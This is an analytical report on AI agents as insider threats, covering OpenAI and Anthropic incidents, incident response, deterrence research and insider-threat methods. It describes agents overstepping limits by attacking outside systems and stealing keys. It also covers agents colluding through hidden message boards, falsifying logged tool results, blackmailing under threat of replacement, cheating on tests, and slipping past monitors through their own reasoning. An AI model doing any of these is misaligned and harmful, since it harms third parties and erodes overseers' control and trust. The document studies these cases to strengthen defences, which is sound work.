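The reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The reviewers took no payment but accepted free use of the model, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR states that every redaction important to its conclusions was marked.

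The reviewers' agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The review therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did but not its account of how staff responded.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Staff began the review on 23 July. That day they found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By 24 July they had identified three incidents.

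In each of the first three incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured test environment had left the connection open, so the model did not have to break out of the environment to get online. Anthropic later found a fourth incident with the same cause.

| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's; in the most aggressive, it also deleted a user account | The company's system stopped responding |
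| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The public package registry's own checks removed the package within an hour |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of tokens |

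No monitor or staff member stopped any of these attacks. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

These four cases are separate from the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, in which the institute deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic says the institute no longer provides it by default.

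### The agent that tried to quit

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. After seven more failed attempts to give up, the model looked for other ways to reach the target and eventually broke into a system unrelated to the test.

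If the model had had a working way to quit, the break-in might well have been prevented. Its failed attempts to quit could also have triggered an alert without anyone having to judge its motives, since few harmless sessions would include eight of them. An office agent needs a similar way out, such as being able to return an impossible task to a person without anyone counting it as a failure.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

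### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident because it covered only runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones.

After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

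The search found all four incidents again, which is a useful check on the method. It is weaker evidence that nothing else happened, because staff designed the search after they knew what these incidents looked like. The search would also be unlikely to catch a threat sent to a colleague by internal email, which involves no outside address. A company searching its own agents' histories would need a separate first pass for each kind of misuse, perhaps starting with messages that mention the recipient's private life.

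A search also has to cover more than the agent's own explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. In further experiments, researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

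### Would the new monitors have raised the alarm?

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for and gives no false positive rate, and checking the estimate was outside METR's remit. Staff also had two weeks after the June alert and did not use that time to stop the agents.

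Anthropic tested its monitors on three of its own incidents. An offline monitor would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm, and the tool calls alone raised no flags.

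A company could therefore run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning trace, and investigate if either run raises a flag. This would have caught all three cases, though it would also produce more false alarms.

Blocking individual actions may not be enough. Anthropic tested a safeguard from its coding product that denies dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. In a small number of trials, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried an action similar to the blocked one. Anthropic has since built a monitor for its tests that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

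### Who may stop an agent?

Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

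Even if each step after the 19 July alert had taken the full half hour, these limits would have paused the agents by about 13:03 UTC, before they read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

The effect on the June alert is less certain, because the rule depends on what counts as a false positive. The port sweep was real, and staff knew which test had caused it. If an explanation were enough to dismiss a flag, the run could still have continued. A better rule would require staff to show that someone had authorised the activity. Anthropic has had a related problem with its training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives.

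The company could authorize a security employee on each shift to suspend the email-and-files agent without asking the department that uses it. An hour's pause would delay some filing and a few replies. An agent that maintains servers is harder to stop safely, so its owners should decide in advance what state to leave the servers in.

The company cannot pause its agent for every alert if most alerts are false. It could pause the agent immediately for strong signals, such as the use of a credential nobody issued to the agent, and have weaker ones checked again before deciding whether to pause.

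Responders should also plan the shutdown somewhere the agent cannot read. The agent in the 2025 blackmail tests learned of its replacement from company email, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool while staff were investigating them. If the alert concerns a threat, responders should first remove the agent's ability to send or publish, so that it cannot carry out the threat. Someone should then tell the person it threatened that the decision is no longer theirs. Nobody has tested this order in a coercion case, but the MJ Rathbun case illustrates the danger of delay, since the operator left that agent running for six days after it published its attack.

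### Revoking access and finding what is left

Once the agent has stopped, the company should revoke the agent's credentials and any others it could have read. If the agent has searched every mailbox, these include every password that someone has pasted into an email.

After an alert, responders may also have to replace the keys that make credentials valid. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the signing key that the package store used to mark access tokens as genuine. They left key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, agents running a different model found the material and code and gave themselves administrator access again. Cancelling the old tokens would not have prevented this, because the agents could make new ones.

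OpenAI's responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. In the email-and-files company, responders would similarly search for forwarding rules, shared links, new accounts with outside services and tasks the agent had scheduled.

Copies of the model can be just as hard to find. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, then found another little-used version still running on 29 July. A register of agents, of the kind the Australian Signals Directorate recommends, would speed up this search.

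An agent can also return to old behavior after a clean-up. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first message board. After staff rebuilt the package store, agents running that model devised a new way to leave each other messages there. Most companies do not train their own models, but their agents may keep notes or reusable skills. Staff should check both before restarting an agent, because a saved workaround could lead it to repeat the misuse under a new credential.

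### Preserving logs that may be false

Responders should copy the evidence before they delete anything. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face's credentials were among them. If staff had deleted those files without copying them, they might have taken longer to connect the two investigations.

A preserved log can still be wrong, because agents can falsify what it records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained tool results that agents had falsified. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed a particular word, but the recorded output was a different word. The agents had tampered with the software that executes commands so that they could appear to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

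OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that agents never edited the log itself, and that the log accurately recorded a false result. A hash chain would not reveal that the result was false, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written. Investigators need to compare the agent's transcript with records from systems the agent did not control, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

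### Telling those affected and restarting

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. In both cases, the people affected had credentials to replace, so they needed to know before the investigation was complete. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and review recent account activity.

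A first notice can therefore be short. It should state which data or systems the agent reached, when, and what the recipient should do now, but leave out the agent's motives, since Anthropic had to revise its account of them. For a leak like that of the salary table, those notified would include the employees whose pay it lists and whoever received it.

OpenAI's revised plan requires someone to have the authority to approve restarts as well as shutdowns. On 7 July, the tests resumed after staff had blocked the known flaw, but before those in charge understood what the agents had been doing with their access. OpenAI now restores each type of work separately, with its own network limits and monitoring. Whoever approved the email-and-files agent's return to work would first need to know whether it had sent the salary table through error, manipulation or choice, because the remedy depends on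 the cause.

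## Can an AI agent be deterred?

There is little evidence that punishing an AI agent changes what it does. Clear rules and a permitted way out of an impossible task have worked much better, though the tests mostly covered cheating on programming tasks rather than coercion or leaks. The people and companies that run agents are easier to deter because they can foresee a penalty and have something to lose.

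### Deterrence, prevention and denial

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by making them expect that it would leave them worse off. The email-and-files agent is deterred if it never tries to send the salary table to a stranger because it expects the company to notice and shut it down. If the agent does try and the mail system blocks the message, that is prevention, which makes the act impossible whatever the agent expects.

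*Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on international security, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm that outweighs the gain, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attempt will fail. A mail filter can therefore both block a harmful email and deter an agent from trying to send one, but it deters only an agent that knows about the filter.

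### What deters people

Theorists since Cesare Beccaria in the eighteenth century have distinguished the certainty of punishment from its severity. The classical account also holds that punishment should come quickly. The evidence strongly favours certainty as the stronger deterrent. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department research summary, finds that the chance of being caught deters people far more than even a draconian penalty, and that lengthening already long sentences has at best a very modest effect.

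In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin argues that the certainty of apprehension matters, not the severity of the punishment. People can respond only to the risk they perceive, and Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, identifies perceived certainty as the most important factor. He also reports that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

Some pooled analyses find that sanctions have a moderate effect on whether employees follow information-security rules, while others find almost none. Many of the underlying studies rely on employees' self-reports.

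Some insider-risk specialists therefore recommend "positive deterrence", which means treating staff fairly and supporting them so that they want to protect the organisation. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article by proponents of the approach, lists fair pay, flexible work, help with personal problems and constructive supervision as ways to do this. It argues that most insiders who do harm started out as loyal employees, and that heavy monitoring can itself create resentment. It cites a survey of insider-risk practitioners in which organisations whose staff felt better supported had less insider misbehaviour. This does not prove that the support caused the difference, since good management could produce both. The article recommends support in addition to monitoring and technical controls.

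### When is misuse worth it?

A simple model combines these ideas. Misuse is unattractive when

(1 − *d*) · *B* − *d* · *S* < *V*.

Here *d* is the chance of detection, *B* is the gain from misuse, *S* is the sanction, and *V* is the value of the best permitted alternative. The left side is what misuse brings on average: the gain if nobody detects it, minus the sanction if somebody does. Rearranging gives the detection rate that a company needs:

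*d* > (*B* − *V*) / (*B* + *S*).

Suppose the gain is 10, in any unit:

| Sanction *S* | Best permitted alternative *V* | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 67% |
| 0 | 0 | 100%, which is impossible |
| 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | 6 | 27% |

No detection rate below 100% will deter an agent that is unaffected by sanctions and has no worthwhile alternative to misuse. If the agent has an alternative worth 6, a detector that catches just over 40% of misuse is enough to deter it, even without sanctions.

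The formula holds only if detection comes early enough to cancel the gain. With blackmail it could, if the company learns of the threat and goes ahead with the shutdown anyway. But if the company discovers a leak the next day, the union's negotiator already has the salary figures. The agent then keeps *B* whether or not anyone catches it, and the condition becomes *B* − *d* · *S* < *V*, so late detection deters only if there is a sanction. With a sanction of 5 and an alternative worth 6, the company needs to detect more than 80% of misuse instead of 27%.

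### Does an agent have stable goals?

The deterrence model describes a person who knows roughly what they want, so it may not fit an AI agent, whose apparent preferences can change with the wording of a prompt.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models with a standard questionnaire that measures impatience through choices between a small reward today and a larger one later. A sentence telling the models they were under pressure raised their measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when they had already answered the questions once. The researchers think the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer.

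A company can't find out an agent's *B* or *V* by asking it, because a model's answers about what it would do are also a poor guide to its behaviour. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. The researchers then gave it small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so it could pass every test only by breaking the rules. It cheated in 86% of 120 attempts.

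Some models behave as if they weigh costs and benefits. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a printer toner supplier for a fictional company. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for an uncertified one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt only stated the requirement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied in only 34% of runs. When the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, it complied in every run.

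The last two results fit the model, but the first does not, because an agent that only compared costs would be least obedient when nobody had mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that the small fine turned a prohibition into a price, as in a well-known study in which parents came late more often after day-care centres began fining them for it. But five of the 12 models obeyed every time, with or without the small fine.

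The inequality is therefore more useful for predicting how a given model will respond to a given set-up than for describing the model's lasting desires. Researchers can change one term of the inequality at a time and see whether misconduct falls.

### Do sanctions work on agents?

The most direct test is a simulated town in which agents could punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran it with agents based on xAI's Grok and sanctioned those whose crimes the system could prove. In one of their studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Offenders also later targeted the agents that had reported them.

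Weak proof does not explain the failure. When agents could report crimes from anywhere and every action was kept in a signed record, the system proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. The signed record may have deterred the other agents, since crimes were lower with the record in four of five paired runs. When software blocked criminal actions before they took effect, no crimes occurred, although agents attempted 341 across 18 runs.

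This was a harsh test of deterrence because the worst offender's prompt encouraged its behaviour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also used models from only one family, and two of the three authors designed the record-keeping system they tested. The result is still plausible, because a sanction can affect an agent's later choices only if the agent remembers it and gives it some weight.

Threatening to shut an agent down won't deter it if it doesn't mind being shut down, and if it does mind, the threat gives it a reason to coerce whoever could carry it out. Two experiments suggest that relying on this threat is risky, though neither presented shutdown as a punishment for misconduct, so neither is a true test of deterrence. In the programming experiment by Ozer and Nti, the three models that cheated in the main test did so about as often with a threat of shutdown (67%) as without one (68%). In the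 2025 blackmail study, a threat of replacement was one of the triggers for blackmail.

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) told some agents that another agent had edited a forbidden file without penalty, and told others that someone had blocked and reversed the edit as a violation. No agent in either group edited the file, so the experiment could not show whether learning of another agent's punishment reduces misconduct.

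Human penalties have rough equivalents for AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) compares fines to lower scores, and exclusion from a market to loss of access. Removing an agent's access mainly helps by preventing further harm, which it does whether or not the threat of removal affects the agent's behavior. Lower scores during training change the model itself, and this can also work without the model predicting a penalty.

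Classical deterrence requires agents to anticipate sanctions, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds no sign in the record of AI incidents that they did. It also warns that penalising misconduct in training may teach a model to evade detection unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. For example, a model penalised for incriminating reasoning may stop writing it down but continue the misconduct.

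Training can also reward misconduct that the grader does not notice. In one training task, an OpenAI agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. OpenAI found that the agent exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does being watched change behaviour?

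In a version of the 2025 blackmail test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before acting. The model wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs and that it was a test in 64.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

Deterrence by observation is only one possible explanation for this result. A model that believes it is in a test may expect someone to be watching, which raises *d*, but it may also conclude that the executive is fictional and that there is nothing to gain, which lowers *B*. Anthropic also did not assign the model's belief at random, so whatever made the model call the situation real may also have made it more likely to blackmail.

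Ozer and Nti tested observation more directly. In half of the programming attempts, they told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change after the task:

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 68% | 70% |
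| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 100% | 100% |

Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the notice. Across the five originally planned models, which did not include Kimi or Gemini, the notice had no statistically significant effect. The large drop in Kimi's cheating suggests that a warning can help with some models, but a company would have to test its own models.

The notice did not make DeepSeek and Qwen cheat less, but it did make them consider more often whether someone would detect their cheating. DeepSeek considered this in 53% of its cheating attempts, up from 18%, and Qwen in 62%, up from 17%. In one attempt, Qwen edited the forbidden test file and prepared an excuse for a possible audit, reasoning that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

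The notice mentioned no penalty, and the audit would come only after the task. According to the inequality, detection after the task should have no effect without a penalty. But GPT-5.6 and Kimi cheated less, perhaps because the notice reminded them that the rule mattered.

### A permitted way out

The strongest results come from giving agents an acceptable alternative when they cannot complete a task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so any agent that passed had cheated. Letting agents end the attempt by flagging the task for a human reduced cheating on one set of realistic software tasks from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

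These results fit the inequality because the flag raised *V* and the agents faced no new penalty. The flag reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly.

A year later, Ozer and Nti found an even larger effect with newer models. They told the agent to follow the specification, leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and added, "Reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome." With these instructions, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Without them, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of comparable attempts. The instructions both clarified the rule and gave the agent an honest way to finish, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

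Zhang gave three newer models the option to ask for clarification, escalate to a human, refuse or stop. None edited a protected test unless a message falsely claimed that a person had given permission. With that message, GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in 2 of 7 runs in one set-up, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 1 of 5 in another. An agent with these options can therefore still act on a forged approval. The experiment does not show whether the options prevented cheating, because the groups were very small and every agent had the same options.

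The OpenAI incident shows what can happen without one. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. After reasoning for a long time, the agent attacked the package store to try to reach the internet, but failed. In the later tests, agents working on harder tasks were more likely to take part in the message board and the attack. The Anthropic model that failed to abandon its task and then broke into an outside system had a similar problem.

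Time pressure can make a permitted option less attractive. In the toner experiment, the certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver, while the others took two or three days. One version stated the rule neutrally and mentioned only a small, unlikely fine. When an employee stressed an urgent deadline in that version, none of the 12 models obeyed the regulation in more than 9% of runs. Adding an instruction to follow the law regardless of what the user asked fully restored compliance only in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash.

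The option to hand a task back to a person would probably help the agent with email and file access most when it only needs to finish the task or be excused from it. An agent trying to prevent its own replacement has less reason to hand the task back if that person can still go ahead with the replacement.

### How much do instructions help?

A ban with no penalty or monitoring doesn't change any term in the inequality, but it can still change behaviour. The direct bans in the 2025 study cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail by more than half, but its leaks by only about a fifth. Agents evidently follow some rules without being threatened, but not reliably when a rule conflicts with a strong goal.

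The wording of a rule can greatly affect how often an agent cheats. On the simpler of two sets of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of attempts when Zhong and colleagues told it only to pass all tests without changing them, and in 1% when they told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the stricter instruction, o3 still cheated in 33% of attempts. On the more complex software tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

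OpenAI reports a much larger effect for its products. After the Hugging Face incident, it created a test of how often models compromise computer systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the company's production scaffolding and instructions, which encourage models to stay within bounds, than with the simpler instructions it uses in research tests.

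OpenAI changed the scaffolding and the instructions together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The phrase "could fall" may also describe the best case. If half of 1,200 agents would otherwise attack a system, about six still would after a hundredfold reduction, and one could be enough if it shares its method with the rest.

### Would constant observation be enough?

One objection to all these experiments is that a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that passes safety tests and misbehaves only in deployment. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, which is true by definition but does not show how common such agents are.

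A practical reply is that a company mainly needs good behaviour, whatever the reason. If an agent behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching, the company can watch it all the time. Employers can rarely do this with staff, who resent it and have private lives, but software can record every tool call an agent makes.

The reply works only if being watched is what changes the agent's behavior. An agent that behaves well in tests because it thinks they aren't real would behave differently in a real office, however closely the company watched it. The auditor notice also failed to reduce cheating by three of the five models that cheated. Constant observation would still help with those models if the monitor could block an action before it took effect, but this would prevent misconduct rather than deter it.

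An agent may also find out where monitoring is weak. OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered little of its research testing, where agents obtained credentials for one of its security tools. An agent with that kind of access could learn that it was less likely to be caught than the company deploying it had implied. The company should therefore keep the agent from reading or changing the monitoring system, and avoid predictable gaps such as reviewing only weekday activity.

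### Deterring the people and companies behind agents

A company can lose money, remember past penalties and change its plans to avoid new ones. Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, is therefore more likely to deter a company than any sanction is to deter its agent. The company can respond by limiting the agent's access or paying someone to review the agent's messages.

Suppose a company would save $100,000 a year by not reviewing its agent's outgoing email. If skipping the review adds a 5% chance each year of having to pay for a leak, the company has a financial reason to do the review only if a leak would cost it more than $2 million. If a leak would cost less, the company might skip the review and treat any payout as a business expense.

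The company's incentives can also affect the agent through the instructions it receives. In the toner experiment, news that another company had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. But when the prompt included a board policy of minimising costs, five models almost never obeyed the regulation, whatever the fine. A penalty large enough to make directors change such a policy could therefore improve the agent's behaviour. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave fine amounts out of the prompt if their model treats fines as a price.

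Liability also depends on proof, and the company usually holds the logs. In one version of the simulated town, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the central system that judged every report. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the organisation's agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 accusations that the organisation made against innocent agents. A shared record that each organisation could check for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions. Real companies could not share full logs of their email, but they could let an outside auditor hold a copy or verify that nobody had altered the original.

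Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from looking for misuse. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching old transcripts, and a company that expected a large fine for each discovery might not search at all. Lower penalties for companies that report incidents promptly would reduce this problem, as long as those companies still paid for the harm.

Individual users can lose their access or their jobs. The board member who asked Gemini for leverage over Raj might have held back if she had known that another director would see requests for personnel files. Anonymous operators, such as the person who ran MJ Rathbun, are harder to deter. A model developer could have closed that person's account, but the agent could have continued on another company's model.

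## Which insider-threat methods for staff work for AI agents?

Limited access, separation of duties and activity monitoring work for AI agents much as they do for staff. Methods that depend on a person's history, feelings or career mostly need to be replaced, usually with testing. Most US insider-threat rules still cover only people, and the EU's main duties for organisations that deploy high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027.

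### How a programme for staff works

*Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends 22 practices, based on more than 3,000 insider cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University. The practices start before hiring, when an employer should check an applicant's convictions, credit, qualifications and past jobs, and check more thoroughly for positions that need more trust. Contractors should get the same checks. In one case, a contractor who administered an organisation's systems took confidential data on millions of its customers. The contractor's company had claimed to have done a background check, but a check would have found the contractor's criminal history of illegally accessing computers.

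After hiring staff, an employer explains its rules, has staff sign them every year, limits their access and divides sensitive duties. One government network administrator, the only person with the network passwords, refused to hand them over. His employer dismissed him and had him arrested, then spent nearly two weeks locked out of its main network.

Employers also monitor activity and encourage staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. In some of the cases, supervisors had noticed minor misconduct but did nothing because it broke no policy. Gardner and colleagues recommend investigating every report. The employer might review the person's access and recent activity, and offer confidential help with whatever is causing the behaviour. When someone leaves, the employer removes their access.

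Government programmes have a similar structure. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), from the US National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), covers the appointment of a senior official, programme staff, training, access to information, network monitoring, and analysis and response. CISA's guide, revised in September 2026, is for any organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, it covers violence as well as data loss, and has new material on visitor screening and hostile departures. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes separate January 2026 advice on programmes that combine physical security, cybersecurity and staff awareness.

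### The critical path to an insider act

Many programmes draw on the critical-path model, which Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015. In this model, a harmful act comes at the end of a sequence. A person has a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, and then comes under stress, for example from debt or a demotion. Concerning behaviour follows, and the employer ignores it or handles it badly. Most people who start on this path never do any harm, and the model is meant to show employers where they could step in.

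A case from Gardner and colleagues fits most of this sequence. A government agency's lead software engineer learned that the agency planned to outsource her project, demote her and cut her pay. She began writing the code in an obscure way, filed a grievance and took leave. The agency denied the grievance, and she resigned. Before leaving, she deleted the only known copy of the source code for a safety-related system but kept an encrypted copy at home. It took nine months to get the key from her. The agency could have stepped in when it planned the demotion or considered the grievance, or it could have required a second copy of the code.

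The most common stressors in the Carnegie Mellon collection are dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245), well ahead of an internal job change (55) and new financial problems (33). These counts don't show how dangerous a resignation is, because they leave out people who resigned and did no harm. Similarly, an earlier study found that 30% of insiders who sabotaged computer systems had previously been arrested, but about 30% of all US adults have been arrested by the age of 23, so the study's figure doesn't show that an arrest record is a warning sign.

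The path has a rough equivalent for an agent. Training gives the agent a predisposition, and a goal conflict or a threat of replacement takes the place of stress. Repeated attempts after a refusal count as concerning behaviour. The OpenAI incident is a good example of an organisation mishandling the signs. Staff saw agents misusing the package store weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

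But the path can also be too short for anyone to step in. In one run of the 2025 blackmail test, the model went from reading about its shutdown to sending a threat within a single short task. In Raghav's experiment, a probe of the model's internal activity gave little warning even one call before a leak. A manager can talk to an unhappy employee over several weeks, but the useful time to act with an agent is usually before it starts work, by removing the goal conflict or the access.

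### How common are insider incidents?

No good estimate exists for staff. The Carnegie Mellon collection includes only insiders whom a court convicted or found liable, so it leaves out those who were never caught and those whose employers dealt with the matter quietly.

Surveys cover more organisations but disagree. In a 2019 commercial survey by the Ponemon Institute, which Gardner and colleagues cite, 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. Industry research that SecureWorld quotes without naming its source found that 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and that 21% of those, or about 16% of all the organisations, had more than 20 incidents in that time. The surveys probably defined incidents differently. A 2017 survey by Carnegie Mellon, the US Secret Service and CSO Magazine, which the security vendor Forcepoint sponsored,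 attributed 20% of electronic crime to known or suspected insiders.

Detection times vary widely. Apollo Research mentions human insiders who hid their actions for decades. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told SecureWorld that most organisations reconstruct incidents only after the personnel or legal department raises a concern. Nahum has an interest in making this claim because he sells an alternative, but Anthropic's searches of old transcripts followed much the same pattern.

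Carl Windsor of the security company Fortinet told SecureWorld that most insider data loss is routine negligence, such as emailing a file to the wrong address. Even CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exemption. The real leaks through agents also came mostly from mistakes, so a programme designed to detect only malice would miss most of the harm from both staff and agents.

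### Method by method

| Method for staff | What it becomes for an agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege and separation of duties | The same, except that two copies of one model are not two independent people | Yes |
| Activity monitoring | A record of every tool call, with a baseline that the company rebuilds when the model changes | Yes |
| Background checks | Tests in a mock version of the company's own systems | With changes |
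| Policies and training | Written instructions, plus software that enforces the important ones | With changes |
| Reporting by colleagues | Reports about the agent from staff | With changes |
| New checks after a promotion | New tests after a change of model, instructions or tools | With changes |
| Removal of access on departure | Removal of credentials, memory, scheduled tasks and spare copies | With changes |
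| Support for staff under stress | A permitted way to hand back an impossible task | Barely |
| Discipline and prosecution | Nothing that reliably deters the agent, though the people and companies behind it can still face penalties | No |

Reporting by colleagues works better when the colleagues are people. On the OpenAI agents' message board, most agents joined the attack instead of reporting it. Staff can notice things that software misses, especially veiled threats, because the recipient knows what the threat refers to. But the recipient may be too embarrassed to tell their manager. Employers' confidential help for troubled staff could therefore be more useful for someone an agent has threatened. In the email-and-files company, an executive in Kyle Johnson's position would need to be able to call someone who could suspend the agent without first asking about the affair.

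The team also needs different people when the insider is an AI agent. Gardner and colleagues include managers, personnel officers, lawyers, security staff, data owners and software engineers. The personnel office has less to contribute for an agent, but the team has to include whoever writes the agent's instructions and grants its permissions.

### Testing in place of vetting

A background check looks for past misconduct, while in a test the employer gives the agent an opportunity for misconduct and records what it does. An employer can run a thousand such tests on an agent overnight, which would hardly be possible with a job applicant. Apollo Research recommends adversarial tests that match the agent's actual use. For the email-and-files agent, the test would use a copy of the company's mail system with invented staff, fake secrets and the same permissions.

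The number of tests limits what a clean result can show. If *n* independent runs produce no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, the rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million sessions. To rule out a rate above ten in a million, the company would need about 300,000 clean runs.

Even that calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in the test, which is doubtful because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). If safe and unsafe models pass the test equally often, the result is as uninformative as the arrest records.

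The contractor case also shows the risk of relying on someone else's checks. A developer's published safety tests usually run the model with the developer's own instructions and tools, which differ from those chosen by the company that deploys it.

### Version changes and retirement

Gardner and colleagues suggest investigating staff again when they move to higher-risk roles. They also warn employers not to let disruptive employees escape their records by changing jobs internally. An agent can change much more abruptly than an employee, because a developer can replace the model behind it. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, for example, responded very differently to being told that a task was part of a benchmark. New tools, new instructions or a growing memory can change an agent's behavior as much as a new model can.

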